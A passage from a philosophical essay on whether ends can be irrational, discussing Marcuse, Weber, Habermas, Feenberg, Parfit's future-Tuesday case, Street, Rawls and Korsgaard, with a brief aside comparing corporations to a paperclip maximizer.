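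But the country still has to decide how to use the 80 billion spare hours. The trade unions want to give everyone Thursday and Friday off, a bishop wants a cathedral in every town, and a general wants twice as many missiles. All of them can accept the same figures, so the country can't choose between them by subtracting 120 from 200.

The general might object that the sum is wrong, because a country that neglects its defences will soon lose its free Thursdays. He would be counting the hours spent making missiles as part of the necessary 120 billion instead of the surplus. Part of this disagreement is about facts, such as whether an enemy means to attack and whether more missiles would make an attack less likely, and evidence could in principle settle that part. If the general admits that the missiles make no one safer and says he wants them for the glory of the nation, the statisticians have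 no facts left to check.

The figure of 120 billion also depends on what the statisticians decide to include. Marcuse counts food, clothing and lodging "at the attainable level of culture" as vital needs, so they must decide, for example, whether a decent home has central heating and whether everyone in a town without buses needs a car. A generous list might raise the figure to 150 billion, and a strict one might lower it to 90 billion. The statisticians can calculate the cost of any list, but that calculation doesn't determine what belongs on it.

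Marcuse half acknowledges this when he says that the labour is calculable "provided the available resources were used for this end", since the end must be chosen before the calculation. He still predicts that science will proceed to "the quantification of values" and that the purposes people once left to philosophers and priests will become technical tasks. In one sense he is right. Once people have decided to abolish hunger, agronomists and lorry drivers can do the rest, and learning that the job is feasible may change people's minds about whether to attempt it. Talk of a good society becomes more serious when somebody can calculate what it would require. But while Marcuse has shown how instrumental rationality could serve pacification, it would serve the general's ends equally well.

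### Who may say what other people need?

The calculation works best for food and shelter, which almost everybody wants. Marcuse's standard also includes the free development of needs, and he thinks that most people in the affluent society have the wrong needs. In 1969 the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre attacked this part of his theory in The New York Review of Books. MacIntyre argued that if the majority cannot perceive or feel their true needs, a minority, "which includes Marcuse", will have to voice those needs for them. The majority would then be the objects of other people's benevolence and have no say in it.

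MacIntyre objected that nobody can liberate people from above, because treating them as material for an elite to mould makes them more passive. He thought the Soviet Union had already tried re-educating a majority for its own good. He also argued that a rational person states his beliefs so that others can see what would count as evidence against them, and then exposes himself to criticism. Marcuse's account of false needs does badly on this test, since hardly any sign of contentment can count against it.

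The complaint about power could hold even if Marcuse is right about needs. A doctor may know that her patient has to stop drinking and still have no right to lock him up. But if MacIntyre is right about knowledge, Marcuse is more like a doctor who diagnoses the same disease whether patients feel ill or well. MacIntyre also thought Marcuse had misjudged people in the rich countries. He wrote that most of them are often confused, unhappy and aware of their lack of power, but are also often hopeful, critical and able to grasp the chances of happiness and freedom in front of them.

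Malinovich (1982), in *On Herbert Marcuse and the Concept of Psychological Freedom*, found a good example of how the diagnosis can go wrong. In an earlier book, *Eros and Civilization*, Marcuse attributed the pleasure of a tailor who delivers a perfectly fitting suit, or a beautician who fixes a perfect hairdo, to the anticipation of a reward or the satisfaction of playing a part in the apparatus. Malinovich observes that he seems not to have considered that some people simply enjoy tailoring. Elsewhere he hoped for "areas of withdrawal" in place of "massive fun and relaxation", and she suspects that a majority would prefer the fun. His complaints about noise and bad manners in chapter 9 make plausible her suspicion that some true needs are Marcuse's own preferences.

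Marcuse had partly answered the charge of elitism in *One-Dimensional Man*. He writes in the introduction that the distinction between real and immediate interests "must be validated", and that the people concerned must come to see it for themselves. The sociologist Lucien Goldmann (1971) quoted a passage from *Eros and Civilization* in which Marcuse asks "who has the right to establish and impose objective scales of value", and concluded that Marcuse's sharp division between the reason of the few and the everyday consciousness of the many led him, against his own democratic spirit, towards a temporary dictatorship of the wise. Marcuse (1971) repeated his answer in *A Reply to Lucien Goldmann*, quoting his own earlier statement that the alternative was "the struggle for a real democracy" and no kind of elite rule. He argued that only a majority could make a socialist revolution and that,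 since no such majority existed yet, minorities of students, workers and black radicals had the task of political education.

Education leaves the pupil free to disagree, so this is a much better position than the one MacIntyre attacked, but Marcuse did not hold to it firmly. In the 1978 interview he told Malinovich that "elite" was for him "in no way a curse word". An elite already governed, he said, so the change would only replace one elite with another, though the new one would answer to the people below. He also defended a transitional period of intolerance, in which a professor could argue for cutting social services in a lecture open to free criticism, but a propagandist could not argue for it in public. People's ability to discover their real interests for themselves depends greatly on what they are allowed to hear, so a minority that shuts out the opposing case can no longer cite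 their agreement as evidence.

In the same interview, Marcuse said that one verifies his theory by explaining it so that anyone who is not a "half-wit" or wholly illiterate can see it through his own experience. This sounds like the test MacIntyre was asking for, but it is hard to fail, because Marcuse added that people "don't have to agree with it" as long as they know what it is about.

### Criticism without a fixed human nature

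Malinovich thought that only a theory of human nature could settle which needs are true, and that the schools of psychology disagreed too much to provide one. Marcuse had used Freud's theory of the instincts for this purpose in *Eros and Civilization*. But he told her in 1978 that there is no "immutable human nature", and that "you can make with human beings whatever you want to".

The second remark is awkward for Marcuse. If people are that malleable, a society could presumably produce citizens who love forty-hour weeks and take pride in their missiles. He could still object that they might die in a war, but it is less clear what objection he could make to their everyday lives.

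Later philosophers in his tradition looked for a way around the problem. In *The Idea of a Critical Theory* (1981), Raymond Geuss examined the proposal that a person's real interests are those he would form with adequate knowledge and without coercion. On this approach, the critic looks for beliefs that people would abandon if they learned how they came to hold them. For example, a man might replace his car every three years because he believes his neighbours despise old cars, then learn that the belief came from an advertising campaign and that his neighbours have never noticed what he drives. If he stops wanting the new car, he has corrected himself by his own idea of a good reason, and the critic has not needed a list of true human needs.

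He might also order the car anyway. A critic who follows this method has to accept that answer, whereas Marcuse would have been tempted to look for deeper indoctrination. The method is harder to apply to people who never get to answer under good conditions, because someone else must guess what they would have said.

In *Critique of Forms of Life* (2014), Rahel Jaeggi starts from problems instead of needs. She treats a way of living as an attempt to solve problems, and criticises it when it cannot deal with the difficulties it produces or learn from its failures. Marcuse's example of the arms race fits her approach fairly well, because each government responds to the insecurity its missiles have helped cause by building more. A critic can call this a failure to learn without knowing what human beings are like in every age. But she has to treat insecurity as a problem, which she can do because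 the people involved want to be safe. If they wanted glory and did not care about survival, she would have to argue that survival matters.

### An assumption that most people share

Marcuse insists that his standard is historical, and he is right that what counts as needless toil changes with what a society is able to do. But his preference for less toil and misery does not change in this way. He applies it to every period he discusses and uses it to decide which changes count as progress. He can learn from history that a country has acquired the means to feed everyone and the means to kill everyone, but he needs a further reason to say that it ought to use only the first.

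He would have that reason if pacification were an objective end, one that people have reason to pursue whatever they want. He often writes as if it were, for instance when he calls the satisfaction of vital needs and the reduction of toil and poverty "universally valid standards". His concession that one can logically reject the value of human life does not rule this out. A person can deny that the earth is round without contradicting himself and still be wrong, and someone who sees no point in relieving misery might be consistent but mistaken in the same way.

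But Marcuse never shows that he is mistaken. The claim about the origin of reason assumes the value it would have to prove, and the calculations begin only after someone has chosen the end. Pacification is therefore a premise of Marcuse's argument, and history determines what it requires at a particular time. Pacification may also be an objective end, but defending that view requires an argument Marcuse doesn't give.

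A premise may be enough for a critic of the affluent society, because most of the people he addresses already accept it and he can reason with them from there. He has much less to offer someone who understands the premise but does not care about it.

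## The business that earns money for the sake of earning it

Many people live for something other than an easier and happier life, and some pursue it very effectively. Weber's *The Protestant Ethic and the Spirit of Capitalism* (1905) describes a businessman who keeps earning long after he has enough. He plans carefully, keeps exact accounts and puts his profits back into the firm. He avoids luxury and is embarrassed when people treat him as important. He "gets nothing out of his wealth for himself" except the sense of having done his job well.

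Weber found this attitude in its purest form in Benjamin Franklin's advice to young men in trade. Franklin warns that a man who can earn ten shillings a day and idles away half of it has thrown away five shillings, besides the sixpence he spent while idling. A creditor who hears his debtor's hammer at five in the morning will wait another six months for his money, but if he sees him playing billiards, he will ask for it the next day. Weber notices that Franklin treats idleness as a neglect of duty and not just as foolishness. He contrasts Franklin, who thought a man ought to increase his capital, with the Renaissance banker Jacob Fugger, who refused to retire because he wanted to make money as long as he could.

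Greed does not explain the difference. Weber thinks greed is as old as the human race, and that a cab driver in Naples is greedier and less scrupulous than an Englishman in similar circumstances. He is interested instead in the combination of steady calculation, self-denial and a sense of duty, all directed at earning more.

Weber uses a story about the cloth trade to show what this combination can do. Until about the middle of the nineteenth century, in many branches of the Continental trade, peasants brought their cloth to a merchant in town, who paid the customary price and sold it to middlemen. The merchant worked perhaps five or six hours a day, made a respectable living, got on fairly well with his competitors and spent a long time at the tavern. Then a young man from one of the merchant families went into the country, chose his weavers carefully and supervised them strictly. He called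 on customers himself, adapted the cloth to their wishes and sold large amounts at low prices. The other merchants had to copy him or go out of business. In several cases Weber knew of, the newcomer had only a few thousand in capital, borrowed from relatives.

The old merchants wanted a decent income and a leisurely life, and they could fairly complain that competition now made them work much harder to keep that income. But their customers got cheaper cloth that suited them better, so whether the change defeated people's purposes depends on whose purposes one counts.

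### What is he working for?

Weber imagines asking such men why they are never satisfied. Some might say they want to provide for their children and grandchildren. He doubts this explanation, because the easygoing merchants had children too. He thinks a more accurate answer is that business with its continuous work has become a necessary part of their lives. He finds this irrational from the standpoint of personal happiness, because "a man exists for the sake of his business, instead of the reverse".

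If the owner says he is earning the money for his grandchildren, an internal critic can judge him by that purpose. He is pursuing it badly if the grandchildren already have more than they can spend and would like to see him occasionally. But if he says he simply wants the business to grow, he is like the man who wanted only a high step count. His means are effective, his aims are consistent, and he is not failing at anything he set out to do.

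The businessman may not be irrational even from the standpoint of happiness. Some people love their work and would be miserable in retirement, so for them another year at the office is a sensible way to be happy. Weber's description fits best when the businessman gives up enjoyment and gets little satisfaction in return.

Earning money also had a point for the people who first made a duty of it. Weber traces this sense of duty to the Protestant idea of a calling, work that a person has a religious obligation to do well. Franklin was not devout, but he explained his own attitude by quoting a proverb his Calvinist father had drummed into him, that a man diligent in his business shall stand before kings. A believer could regard his profits as a sign that he was doing his duty. By 1905 Weber thought capitalism no longer needed this support, because a manufacturer who ignored its rules for long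 would lose his business anyway. If such a manufacturer says he earns in order to stay in business, one can still ask why he wants to stay in business.

### Irrational from which standpoint?

Weber gives the example of a farm worker who mows two and a half acres a day at one mark an acre. His employer raises the rate to one and a quarter marks, hoping that he will mow more to earn more. He could easily mow three acres and earn three and three-quarter marks. Instead he considers how much he must mow to earn his usual two and a half marks, and mows only two acres, which leaves him more time to himself.

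The employer may think the mower irrational for turning down money, and the mower may think the same of an employer who never has enough. Both can be right, according to a footnote in the 1920 edition of Weber's book. The economist Lujo Brentano had objected that this discipline and calculation only served an irrational way of life. Weber replied that he agreed, but that nothing is irrational in itself, only from a particular rational standpoint. His examples were a religious life as seen by an unbeliever and an ascetic life as seen by someone who lives for pleasure.

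Anyone who calls a way of life irrational should be able to say what it fails to achieve. Marcuse can, because he judges societies by whether they reduce toil, misery and conflict, so the footnote does not refute him. But it makes it harder for him to claim that the affluent society is irrational in itself, and not just from his own standpoint.

Some standpoints may still be better than others. Refusing medicine may be irrational only from the standpoint of health, but health can still be worth having. Weber did not think that science could settle whether it is. In *Negations*, a collection of his essays, Marcuse quotes Weber's view that scientific work can never establish the value of an ideal. But Weber took ideals seriously. He told a meeting in 1909 that he could not stand it when people turned the highest problems that can move a human heart into questions of economic "productivity".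 He wanted to keep economists from settling questions of value while pretending to measure something.

### Two ways for an economy to be rational

In *Economy and Society*, published after his death, Weber made a similar distinction for whole economies, and Marcuse quotes his definitions. The formal rationality of economic action is the extent to which people can calculate in numbers and actually do so. An economy is formally rational to the degree that it expresses the provision for people's needs in such numbers. Substantive rationality concerns how well the economy provides for people, judged by some standard of value, which Weber says may be "of whatever kind".

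Suppose the harvest fails in a poor district, and a grain dealer there who keeps perfect accounts sells his grain abroad for twice the local price. His business is highly rational in the formal sense. Its substantive rationality is very low by the standard that everyone should have enough to eat, but a finance minister who values foreign currency above everything else could judge the same sale substantively rational.

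Formal rationality is therefore narrower than skill in choosing means, since a family can grow its own vegetables very effectively without writing down any figures. Weber's substantive rationality also demands less than judging whether ends are worth pursuing. It compares an economy with a standard without establishing which standard is right. The famine shows that accounts can be good while people go hungry, but someone who wants to condemn the dealer still has to defend the claim that feeding people matters more than foreign currency.

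### Marcuse's reply to Weber

In *Industrialisierung und Kapitalismus*, a lecture given at the German sociologists' 1964 congress on Weber in Heidelberg, Marcuse (1965) argued that Weber's formal rationality was less formal than it looked. Calculation does not determine its own purpose. Under capitalism, Marcuse says, private firms meet people's needs only when doing so is profitable, and people who own nothing depend on those firms for a living. Both conditions belong to a particular kind of society and do not follow from the idea of accurate calculation, but Weber treats them as if efficiency required them.

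Marcuse observes that, by Weber's own definition, a completely planned economy should be more rational than a capitalist one, because private firms and free markets limit what anyone can calculate. Yet Weber thought planning backward or even impossible. Marcuse attributes this to Weber's belief that modern industry had to separate workers from the ownership of their tools and put a private employer in charge. He concludes that Weber had made private enterprise part of his idea of reason. This is only partly fair, because Weber also objected to planning on grounds of formal rationality, arguing that planners without market prices would not have reliable figures to calculate with.

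Marcuse makes a related point about bureaucracy. Weber held that administration by trained officials is the most rational form because it is precise, disciplined and predictable. But the officials' training does not tell them which policies to carry out. Marcuse writes that "there is no such thing as a means 'as such'". Somebody outside the bureaucracy has to set its goals, perhaps a leader whose authority rests on what Weber called charisma, the devotion that an exceptional person inspires. Marcuse argues that if all rationality belongs to the administration, the power that directs it must be irrational.

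That last step needs a further argument. Officials cannot derive a policy of educating children from the rules of good filing, but this does not make the policy irrational, because it may have reasons of another kind. Hume would say that every chain of calculation starts from something a person wants, and he would not consider that a fault in the calculation. Marcuse is right that efficient administration can't guarantee good government, but this alone does not show that anything about such administration is irrational.

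Marcuse says that capitalist rationality turned irrational through its own development. Weber's frugal businessman had become a danger to an economy that needed people to keep buying unnecessary goods. Firms now had to make things that wore out, which Marcuse calls "methodical irrationality". He adds that the accounting Weber admired reached its greatest triumph in calculations of how many people a nuclear war would kill on each side. His complaint here is that the wealth and power industry produces are destroying things people value, and no longer that the ends come from outside.

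Marcuse also denies that technology is neutral. "Not only the application of technology but technology itself is domination", he says, because the purposes of those who rule shape the design of the machines. But the lecture ends more hopefully. Marcuse thinks that a society could change technical reason, and that automation could one day free people from the work that now binds them. He admits that Weber, who thought this utopian, looked right for the time being.

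### Habermas keeps the machines and limits their reach

Four years later Jürgen Habermas, a younger Frankfurt School philosopher, answered Marcuse in *Technik und Wissenschaft als “Ideologie”?* ("Technology and Science as 'Ideology'", 1968), which distinguished purposive action from communication. An engineer who chooses cables for a bridge is acting purposively, and if she chooses badly the bridge may fall down. The townspeople are communicating when they discuss whether they need the bridge, who should pay for it and whose house has to go. They have to give each other reasons and reach an understanding. If the mayor breaks his promise to a homeowner, the bridge is unaffected, but the homeowner has a justified complaint against him.

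Habermas thinks that people can deal with nature only in the first way. Feenberg (1996), in *Marcuse or Habermas*, explains that Habermas regarded the hope for a new science as a romantic myth because it applied the model of human conversation to things that cannot converse. Following the anthropologist Arnold Gehlen, Habermas describes technology as a gradual extension of the human body and mind, as when a hammer strengthens the arm or spectacles improve eyesight. If he is right, technology is a project of the whole human species, not of capitalism, so engineers in a socialist country might build different bridges but would still want to know what holds a bridge up.

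He still accepts much of Marcuse's criticism. He agrees that technical thinking has spread into matters that people ought to settle by discussion. A government may see its whole task as keeping the economy running, so nobody asks the citizens how they want to live. On this view, the calculations in RAND's basement war game could be sound, but they do harm when they replace public argument about whether to have the missiles.

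Habermas's diagnosis is more precise than Marcuse's, since it does not require anyone to invent another physics. It also gives reason a role in judging ends, which Hume thought impossible. Habermas believes that there is a moral rationality that can progress as science does, and that capitalist societies have held it back while developing science, markets and administration. Besides reporting their preferences, the townspeople can learn that one of their arguments was unfair and withdraw it. But this works only if they care whether the others have reason to agree, and a man who wants the bridge and does not mind whom he ruins may never join the discussion.

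Other readers think Habermas gave up too much. Moyer (1992), in *Habermas vs. Marcuse*, objects that if people can relate to nature only by controlling it, they can never be reconciled with it, and so never be truly free. The sadness of that conclusion is not evidence against it. Anyone who thinks another relation to nature is possible has to say what it would be like.

### What counts as efficient

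Feenberg defends the more modest part of Marcuse's position. He thinks Habermas made Marcuse sound sillier than he was. He writes that Marcuse "does not recommend chatting with nature" but wanted people to recognise that natural things have possibilities of their own and to take these into account when designing and using technology. Feenberg suggests comparing the buildings of Mies van der Rohe, which he associates with sheer technical power, with those of Frank Lloyd Wright, which were designed to fit in with their surroundings.

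His best argument is about efficiency. Its definition, the ratio of outputs to inputs, is the same in a capitalist country, a communist country or an Amazonian tribe. But Feenberg points out that nobody can use it without deciding what to count as an input, an output, a waste product or a hazard. If a timber company counts only logs and wages, the most efficient method may be to cut down the whole hillside at once. If it also counts the river that fills with mud and the years the forest needs to grow back, a slower method may be more efficient. Each society decides what to count, and equipment built to suit one decision may be of little use for another.

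The same is true of the entrepreneur's accounts. Weber defines capital accounting as a comparison of what a firm's assets are worth at the beginning and the end of a period. If a weaver loses his evenings to stricter supervision, the firm's accounts can accurately show a very good year without recording his loss, because the firm never owned his evenings.

Habermas could reply that efficiency remains a neutral principle even when people apply it in biased ways, just as the principle of equality survives unfair laws. Feenberg anticipates this reply and finds it more persuasive in ethics than in technology. People can use a clear idea of equality to criticise an unequal law. The neutral principle of efficiency also exists, but it is only a ratio of outputs to inputs, so it gives people no reason to care about the river and no basis for correcting its misuse.

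This argument supports much less than Marcuse wanted. It shows that designers make choices about what matters, and that other people may reasonably object to those choices. It gives no grounds for expecting new laws of nature, and Feenberg himself says that the idea of transforming science in that way discredits Marcuse's whole approach. In *An Ambiguous Critique of Technology*, Feenberg also objects that Marcuse blurs the difference between science and politics by calling science "political". Even the modest argument needs a standard from elsewhere, because somebody has to explain why the mud in the river is a harm.

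### Is a company a maximizer?

Some writers see the modern corporation as a paperclip maximizer that already exists. Mishra's *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* recounts the science fiction writer Charles Stross's argument that companies pursue profit as blindly as Bostrom's machine pursues paperclips. Mishra acknowledges that a company has desires and goals only in a metaphorical sense. For the comparison to be exact, a company would have to be a coherent agent, with preferences consistent enough for its choices to count as maximizing expected utility (the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability). A board of three directors can fail this test even if they all want profit and disagree only in their forecasts. Suppose the first director ranks a new factory above a dividend and a dividend above repaying debt. The second prefers the dividend, then the debt,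 then the factory, and the third prefers the debt, then the factory, then the dividend. By two votes to one, the board prefers the factory to the dividend, the dividend to the debt, and the debt to the factory, so no ranking describes the company's preferences.

Competition can make a company look more single-minded than it is because, as Weber saw, firms that ignore the rules of the market tend to disappear. But a firm needs only enough profit to survive, and the pension fund that owns its shares wants the profit to pay pensions. Nicholas Carr compares people, rather than companies, to the paperclip maximizer. Nielsen's *Is AI the Paperclip?* quotes a 2026 passage in which Carr asks whether we are caught in an "AI maximizer" scenario, madly gathering the world's resources to improve AI. His example is Elon Musk, who merged his AI company with his rocket company and said the aim was to understand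 the universe and spread consciousness to the stars. If Musk means it, he wants AI as a means to those ends. His competitors have aims of their own, and presumably none of them would be content to see a rival build the best AI.

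## People with consistent but senseless aims

Weber's businessman lives for money, which most people want to some degree. Philosophers have invented people with much stranger aims to test whether an aim can be irrational in itself. Each invented person has good information, a clear head, effective means and aims that don't conflict, so if he still seems irrational, the reason must be what he wants.

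### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit described a man who cares a great deal about how pleasant or painful his future will be, except that he never cares about pleasure or pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose great suffering on a future Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

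Parfit removes every false belief that might explain this preference, so that Hume could not blame it on a mistake. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one it hurts, and that the calendar is only a convention. He has no other belief that might justify his indifference, such as that suffering on Tuesdays would make him tougher.

Parfit still thinks the man is irrational. The man prefers the worse of two pains only because it will fall on a Tuesday, and that is no reason to prefer it.

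This argument relies on a view about where reasons come from. According to Parfit, someone's reason for reading a book is usually that the book is witty or explains something, and seldom just that he wants to read it. The justification for a desire is usually some feature of the thing desired, so a desire for something with no such feature has no justification. Parfit concludes that it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. By "irrational" he means open to rational criticism, which is a matter of degree.

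Parfit applies this standard sparingly, so it condemns fewer harmless people than it might seem to. He loves cold showers and other people hate them, and he thinks neither preference is a mistake. He also borrows an example from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, wanting there to be parsley on the moon simply because one likes the idea, and calls it an excellent whim. He admits that few actual desires may be irrational in his sense.

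Parfit's clearest cases involve an arbitrary line. One man cares greatly about people who live within a mile of his home, and little about anyone further away. He gives generously to flood victims within the mile but won't help those a mile and a quarter away. Parfit calls this pattern irrational, yet he says that a man who cared about nobody else at all might be deplorable without being irrational. This is odd, since the first man does more good, but Parfit is objecting to a distinction the man cannot justify, not to a lack of kindness.

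### When timing seems to matter

The obvious argument for Parfit's verdict is that a pain hurts just as much whatever day it falls on. Parfit (1984), in *Rationality and Time*, showed that this argument also counts against caring more about one's own pain than about other people's, which many who use it would not accept. He imagines a man called Proximus, who cares more about the near future and knowingly postpones pains even when the delay makes them worse. A critic who thinks that everyone should pursue his own interests tells Proximus that a later pain is no less painful. Proximus can reply that another person's pain is no less painful either, but the critic still cares more about his own. The critic then has to explain why he may take into account who feels a pain if Proximus may not take into account when it is felt.

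Parfit also imagines a patient who wakes up in hospital. Surgeons have to perform his operation without anaesthetic, and afterwards they give patients a drug that makes them forget it. The nurse cannot remember whether he is the man who suffered for ten hours yesterday or the man who will suffer for one hour later today. Most people would hope to be the man who suffered yesterday. They would prefer ten hours of pain to one because the ten hours are in the past, and most would not think this irrational.

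A defender of the Tuesday man can argue from this example that if it makes sense to prefer the longer pain because it is over, then timing is not always irrelevant. Parfit has to reply that being over is a different sort of fact from being on a Tuesday. This is plausible, but it is a judgement about which facts are worth caring about, and it does not follow from a rule of consistency. In *An Interview with Derek Parfit* (1995), he doubted whether anyone could justify caring less about past pain.

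In *Pure Time Preference* (2011), by contrast, Rosemary Lowry and Martin Peterson argue that even if timing is not a rational ground for a preference, it may be a neutral one, so people guided by it are not always irrational. This is plausible when two pains are equally bad and a person simply prefers to have his on a Tuesday. It is harder to accept when he chooses agony over a mild ache, because he then seems to have a strong reason against his choice, though whether he has such a reason is in dispute.

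### Street's defence of eccentrics

Sharon Street defends the Tuesday man in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009). She calls people like him ideally coherent eccentrics. Their values are bizarre but fit together perfectly and do not depend on any factual mistake. On Street's general view, what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from that person's own values, given the facts. She does not believe in a separate truth about what matters that could show all of the Tuesday man's values to be wrong, so if he is fully coherent, he is not making a mistake.

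The man may seem obviously irrational only because readers have not imagined him in enough detail. Richard Chappell (2009), in *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*, sets out the two ways Street fills in the story. In one, the man's feelings change at midnight. From Wednesday to Monday he is content for Tuesday to be dreadful, but on Tuesday he is horrified by what he has arranged and tries to undo it. It is almost as if a different agent took over his body every Tuesday, and the agent who has it on the other days plotted against that one. His apparent irrationality may then be closer to one person mistreating another.

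Or perhaps he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes, and feels the pain but keeps his distance from it, as a Buddhist monk might with hot coals. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that some strange evolutionary history regularly detaches him from pain. If he doesn't suffer on Tuesdays, it is sensible for him to have his operations then.

Chappell replies that Indy doesn't have the attitude Parfit described. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday by noticing that he no longer minded pain. Pain feels different to him on Tuesdays, so he may be choosing Tuesday pain because of how it feels and not because of the day. A case that tests whether someone is indifferent to pain just because it falls on a Tuesday has to be one where the pain feels exactly as it would on any other day.

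Chappell therefore offers Indy a choice, using a machine that can produce any experience. It will give him either the full experience of intense suffering on Tuesday, if necessary by making him believe it is Wednesday so that he cannot detach himself, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he accepts much worse suffering because of the day it falls on, and he no longer looks reasonable.

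Chappell is right that Indy is a poor stand-in for Parfit's man. But Street could give up Indy and keep her general view by saying that a man who chose the machine on Tuesday would be baffling but not mistaken. Chappell still finds real indifference to future Tuesdays intuitively irrational. Most readers will probably share this intuition, but Street asks whether such intuitions are evidence about the Tuesday man's reasons or only reflect our own values.

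It may be possible to criticise him without settling this. As Parfit tells the story, the man does mind the pain when it comes, so on Tuesday he will have a good reason, by his own standards, to want it to stop. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, thinks that all reasons come from what people care about, but accepts that people have reasons now to avoid future agony. He reconciles these views with the rule that if someone will later have a reason to get something, he has a reason now to help bring it about. By this rule, the Tuesday man is ignoring a concern he will have within days, so the criticism appeals to his own concerns.

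Shemmer (2020), in *Subjectivism about Future Reasons or The Guise of Caring*, also traces reasons to what people care about, but he thinks Sobel's defence of the rule assumes what it needs to prove, namely that someone must give weight now to what he will care about later. It doesn't help to point out that he will be the same person. A man's birthday in ten years will be his own, but this is no reason to celebrate it today. Shemmer also imagines a man who will one day lose all his intellectual interests and live for money. It seems strange to say that he must start working now for the success of a life he doesn't find attractive.

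Even if Sobel's rule is correct, it works only because the Tuesday man will change his mind. A critic cannot use it against someone who will want the same senseless thing for the rest of his life.

### Counting grass and causing pain

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in park squares and well-trimmed lawns. The man is intelligent and earns his living by solving difficult mathematical problems for a fee. Rawls thought a person's good depends on the plan of life he would choose with full information and careful thought, so he had to accept that this man's good lies in counting grass. He admitted that it would be natural to look for another explanation first, such as that the man is neurotic and counts grass to avoid other people. But if the man really enjoys nothing else, and nobody can change that, Rawls thought a rational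 plan for him would centre on counting grass.

The grass counter harms nobody, and unlike the Tuesday man, he doesn't choose anything painful. He also enjoys himself, which makes him fairly easy to defend. Parfit would probably group him with people who like cold showers.

Suppose, however, he gets no pleasure from counting. He counts in the rain with cold hands because he wants the total to be as high as possible, and he turns down invitations he would have enjoyed. He is then much like the man who wanted only a high step count, and a critic again has to judge the end itself. She may say he is wasting his mathematical talent, but this assumes he has reason to use it for something better.

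Allan Gibbard imagined an ideally coherent Caligula, named after the Roman emperor, who wants to make other people suffer and has no conflicting values. People willing to leave the grass counter alone can call Caligula cruel, and they have excellent reasons to lock him up. But neither point shows that he is irrational, so whether an aim is wicked is a separate question from whether it is contrary to reason.

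Philosophers disagree about a person who is fully consistent and wants to torture others. Followers of Kant say that he is impossible, because anyone who thought consistently enough would discover that he must respect others. Those who believe in objective ends say that he could exist but would be mistaken about what he has reason to do. Street says that he could exist and would have reason to torture people.

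This last answer sounds appalling, but Street can soften it. A reader's comment on exapologist's *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home* (2013) reports that she separates moral reasons from a person's reasons overall, so Caligula can be immoral even if he has no reason to stop. The commenter also wonders whether Caligula would be a moral agent at all, or something like a cleverer crocodile. His victims can still fight him, but they cannot tell him he has overlooked anything. Horkheimer had the same complaint about the dictator.

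Parfit's early account does not clearly imply that Caligula is irrational either. In *Reasons and Persons*, he considers the claim that reason requires everyone to care about other people's needs, but leaves it open because it is so controversial.

### Can instrumental rationality stand alone?

In *The Normativity of Instrumental Reason*, first published in 1997, Korsgaard (2008) asks why reason requires people to take the means to their ends. She argues that the requirement makes no sense unless there are also some ends that people ought to have.

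Suppose a student says he wants to learn Italian by the summer but spends every evening watching football. If his end is whatever he wants most at the time, then his end each evening is to watch football, and he takes effective means to it. On this account he can never break the rule that we should take the means to our ends, because whatever he does shows what he wanted most. But a rule that nobody can break cannot guide anyone. This is a simple version of Korsgaard's objection to the Humean tradition, which she thinks cannot explain how the rule guides us. To say that the student is failing, we have to think he ought to study Italian even on evenings when he would prefer football, and the strength of his desires cannot explain why he ought to.

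Korsgaard is also dissatisfied with philosophers who simply say it is true that one ought to take the means to one's ends, because they cannot explain why knowing this truth would move anybody. Following Kant, she bases this requirement, like the requirements of morality, on autonomy, a person's capacity to govern himself by principles he gives himself.

If Korsgaard is right, we cannot say that reason requires the grass counter to count carefully without taking a position on whether he has any reason to count. He would still be good at counting, and might find a quick way of dividing up a lawn so that he never counts a blade twice. Korsgaard's argument is about whether he *ought* to choose effective means, so it does not affect instrumental rationality in the sense of a skill.

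Her argument can also be challenged. The student could correct his mistake by giving up Italian, so his fault may be only that he keeps the plan without acting on it. One can find that fault without deciding whether Italian is worth learning. Wallace (2001), in *Normativity, Commitment, Instrumental Reason*, questions Korsgaard's view that choosing an end involves endorsing it. People sometimes pursue ends they think they shouldn't have, and they can do so very cleverly. A man may plan an affair with great care while believing he ought to stay faithful to his wife.

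Even if some ends are required, Korsgaard still has to say which. She looks for the answer in what it takes to be an agent. Someone who pushes chess pieces around at random is not playing chess, even badly. If a person similarly cannot act without accepting certain standards, and those standards forbid cruelty, then Gibbard's supposedly coherent Caligula violates his own commitments whenever he acts.

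David Enoch replied in *Agency, Shmagency* (2006) that Caligula can ask why he should be an agent. He might be just as happy being a "shmagent", which is very similar to an agent but without these commitments. Leffler's *New Shmagency Worries* explains this by comparing chess with "shmess". The rules of chess give no reason to play chess rather than shmess, so someone choosing between them seems to need a reason from elsewhere.

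One answer is that nobody can choose not to be an agent. A chess player can leave the table, but someone who asks for reasons is already deliberating about what to do. This is true but may not be enough. A prisoner whose guards make him play chess every afternoon may still see no reason to try to win. Silverstein argues in *The Shmagency Question* (2015) that Enoch's objection has seemed stronger than it is because both sides misunderstand where the authority of these standards comes from.

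Paakkunainen replies in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* that being an agent could give people reasons even if they had no reason to become agents. This seems right, since a mother has good reasons to feed her child whether or not she had any reason to become a mother. So Enoch's question does not refute Korsgaard, but it makes it important for her to use the same idea of an agent throughout. If an agent is anyone who has aims and acts on them, it is very hard to avoid being one, but Caligula and the grass counter both qualify. If an agent must also respect other people, Caligula is not one, and he can say he does not mind.

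### What would make a pointless aim irrational?

Parfit later made agony central to his case for objective ends. In *Responses*, he considers someone who remembers being burnt or whipped. If all reasons come from desires, what this person remembers gives him no reason to want to avoid such pain in future. The person almost certainly does want to avoid it, but Parfit thinks this doesn't answer the objection. The awfulness of agony should be a reason for wanting to avoid it, and the view he is attacking is incompatible with this.

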